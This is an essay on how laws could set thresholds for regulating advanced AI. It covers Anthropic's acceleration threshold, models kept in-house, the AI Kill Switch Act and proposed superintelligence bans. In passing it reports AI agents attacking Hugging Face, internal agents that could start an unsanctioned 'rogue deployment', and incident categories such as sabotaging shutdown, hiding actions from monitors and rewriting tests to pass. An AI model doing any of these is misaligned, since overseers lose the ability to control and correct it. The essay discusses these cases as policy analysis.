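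### Has Anthropic already crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of AI progress, which the company meets when its models' abilities improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in early November, in a share offering filing quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

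The estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is based on a METR assessment that came out that same week. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. That range is consistent both with Anthropic having "already" crossed the threshold and with it crossing "imminently".

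The pace of progress also takes time to measure. If progress doubled in speed only last month, a twelve-month average would rise by about 8%. Outsiders can't easily check the measurement either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the aim was to keep it from other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had left evidence out. A court would need a way to examine that evidence in private.

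The delay formula assumes a steady doubling time, which Cotra gives reason to doubt. AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so doubling its overall pace by improving methods alone requires them to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and researchers' time. In a simple model where the two matter equally, AI must speed up researchers by the square of that two-to-three figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

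These estimates are very uncertain. But if better models speed up the research that produces the next models, the doubling time will shrink while officials deliberate, and a council that planned for today's pace could still rule too late. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Models that stay inside the company

A duty that begins at release does not cover a model that a company keeps for itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models at both companies that are far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. One option under debate is to reserve future frontier models for internal use,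 which would keep the most powerful systems exempt from such a duty indefinitely.

Such models can still harm outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

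Outsiders can test in-house models if companies give them access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. A regulator that waited for release would have learned of this risk too late to do anything about those models.

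The waiting times also add up. If a company uses a model for six months before releasing it, and officials then take six months to decide, the frontier will have moved by a factor of 8 under the four-month assumption. A law's duties could instead begin when a company first uses a model for anything beyond testing. The law could cover only models that do better on agreed tests than anything the company has released, so that companies wouldn't have to report every experimental version.

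### Staying just under a line

A single threshold gives a company a reason to stop just short of it. Suppose crossing it costs $50 million a year in audits and safeguards, while the next improvement to a model would earn $20 million. The company will hold the improvement back, or look for one that the official test doesn't detect. If the same duties came in five steps of $10 million each, an improvement that crossed one step would still be profitable.

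Careless wording also lets companies escape regulation. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at current cloud prices. On the chips in the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs $139 million and the bill could apply. If the price falls to $1.40, an identical run costs $97 million and the bill doesn't apply.

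The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If a court took "such technology" to mean the particular system, a model released in January would have no revenue from the previous year, and the act would not cover it until the following January. By then the company might have replaced it. Counting revenue from all of a company's AI would fix this.

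Regulators can look for signs of gaming. If several companies report scores of 68 or 69 against a cut-off of 70, and nobody reports 71, regulators have reason to test those models again with new questions. This works poorly when only three or four companies are near the cut-off, because a cluster that small may be chance.

### Should the law wait for human-level AI at all?

Some campaigners would ban superintelligence before anyone gets close to building it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates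 and public figures from the left and right.

If people could not control such a machine, declaring that it exists would come too late to help, which is a strong reason to act early. The slow procedures and fast growth described above strengthen this case. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply to people who dislike bans. Russell calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry that itself sees a significant chance of human extinction.

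An early ban must still define what it prohibits. The statement's organisers define superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, but nobody can apply that test to a machine that doesn't exist yet, so enforcers would have to restrict precursors or computing power instead. The conditions for lifting the ban are also vague, because the statement doesn't specify how large a consensus must be or how to measure public support.

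The institute's reading of its own poll shows how easily people can stretch the second condition. In the poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because a person can want some regulation without opposing the race.

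The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, offered a more enforceable version in a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, which is still only a proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors could check computing power and chips without deciding how intelligent any machine was. But better training methods would weaken the computing limit over time, and research is much harder to track than chips.

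Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the threshold for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no level of general ability brings sudden effects on society. Businesses and public services take years or decades to adopt a new technology, so knowing that AGI had arrived would not help a government decide what to do next. On this view, a law triggered by AGI focuses on the wrong event, and officials would do better to follow how people use AI and how much power they give it.

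Their argument is most persuasive about the wider economy. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day it finishes training, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need businesses to adopt them. These exceptions are good reasons for triggers based on automated research and hacking, but not for one based on AGI, because a system can cause either problem while being poor at other work.

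In its response to the Sanders–Casar bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank in Washington, argues that a ban would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, which could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower prices. It considers many of the worst risks speculative. It also expects that China would continue developing AI, and that a ban would therefore give up America's lead without removing the danger.

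Supporters of a ban reply that people can have the benefits without superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants powerful tools for science and medicine but not machines designed to replace people. This defends the statement better than it defends the Sanders–Casar bill, whose list of precursors includes general-purpose models that are already useful. On China, Sanders's office notes that the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements. If China refused to sign, ITIF's objection would still hold, unless a system that nobody can control is as dangerous to the country that builds it as to everyone else.

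This dispute is largely about whether a developer could control such a system, which no definition of AGI can settle. ITIF objects mainly to a ban. It wants safety research, testing and security work to proceed alongside development, so it could accept a threshold that imposed only those duties.

### Other ways to start a duty

The main alternatives do not require anyone to declare that a machine has reached human level. Each would miss something different.

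| Design | What starts the duty | What it would miss | Example and status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that rise in steps | Each of several levels of a dangerous ability | Abilities that nobody tests | OpenAI's High and Critical levels, in use as company policy |
| Duties on large developers | The company's size, usually its revenue | A small or unprofitable developer with a dangerous model | California's SB 53, in force; laws in New York and Illinois, due in January 2027 |
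| Duties after incidents | Harm or a loss of control | A first disaster that comes without warning | AI Kill Switch Act, in committee |
| Lines that move by scheduled review | A date in the calendar | Changes between reviews | Yearly updates in the same bill, not yet law |

Using several levels makes each mistake less serious. If officials place a model one level too high, its developer might have to pay for an extra audit instead of facing a ban. The early levels also give officials practice before the decisions become serious. But every added level creates another boundary to dispute, and a model that improves quickly can pass two levels between tests.

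Duties based on company size begin before anyone tests a model, so they can cover a large developer's in-house work if the law is worded that way. They apply equally to harmless and dangerous models, which is acceptable when the law requires a developer to publish a safety plan, but much less so when it requires a shutdown.

Congress may also limit what states can require of large developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one. The revised bill itself had not been published by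 the end of November.

### Waiting for an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require covered companies to be able to cut off users, stop a system from running and shut it down, and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. At a four-month doubling time, the frontier advances about 9% in 15 days.

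Four kinds of event count, if they occur outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

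None of these requires a comparison with human intelligence. Investigators can count deaths and read logs. The fourth is very broad, though, because a programming agent that rewrites a test to pass it is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Companies might have to report thousands of trivial cases, and regulators could overlook an important one.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response to an incident after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The response could range from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

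This is much faster than the European alert procedure, partly because the order comes before any argument about it. A mistake could still do serious harm if hospitals or banks depend on the system. The bill therefore requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as measures such as moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

Under the kill switch bill from Reps. Lieu and Moran, the secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so an alarming test result is not enough. This is narrower than the power described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), which covers shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) also describes the power more broadly, referring to models that the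 government deems too dangerous. Hiding an action from a monitor counts as a covered incident, so the secretary would not always have to wait for serious harm. But a system could behave well until its first serious attack.

The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill makes an exception for red-teaming, or adversarial testing, which it defines as testing in a "controlled environment". The government could argue that the agents had left that environment when they broke into another company. OpenAI could answer that the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The unreleased model is a harder problem, because the bill covers companies that offer "such technology" to third parties. Lawmakers could close both gaps by covering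 every system a large developer runs and any incident that affects someone outside the test.

Lieu's office argues that the government needs a clear process because it has already had to improvise. It says the Department of Commerce "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over their hacking abilities. ControlAI, which wants superintelligence banned, supports the bill as a first step but thinks more work is needed on the risk of extinction. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before January, when it would lapse along with the two bills on superintelligence.

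### Moving the line on a schedule

The same bill would make the department update its definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Officials would consider the burden on small businesses and what the systems can do, among other things. This applies the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* to plan for changes in both the cut-off and the measure it is based on.

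A yearly review is still slow, because at a four-month doubling time the frontier moves by a factor of 8 between reviews. Reviewing every three months would reduce that to about 1.7, but companies would have little time to adapt before the rules changed again, and officials would spend much of the year hearing objections.

A law could make routine changes to its threshold by formula. If it was meant to cover only the leading developers, it could set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the best published result and recalculate it each quarter. The yearly review would then check whether the test still measures anything useful. The formula would also have to use results that companies report confidentially. Otherwise, if one developer had a far stronger in-house model, the threshold would be too low and the law would cover rivals far behind the frontier. A law against a fixed danger should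 not let its threshold rise in this way, because a model that can shut down a power grid is no safer when other models can do it too.
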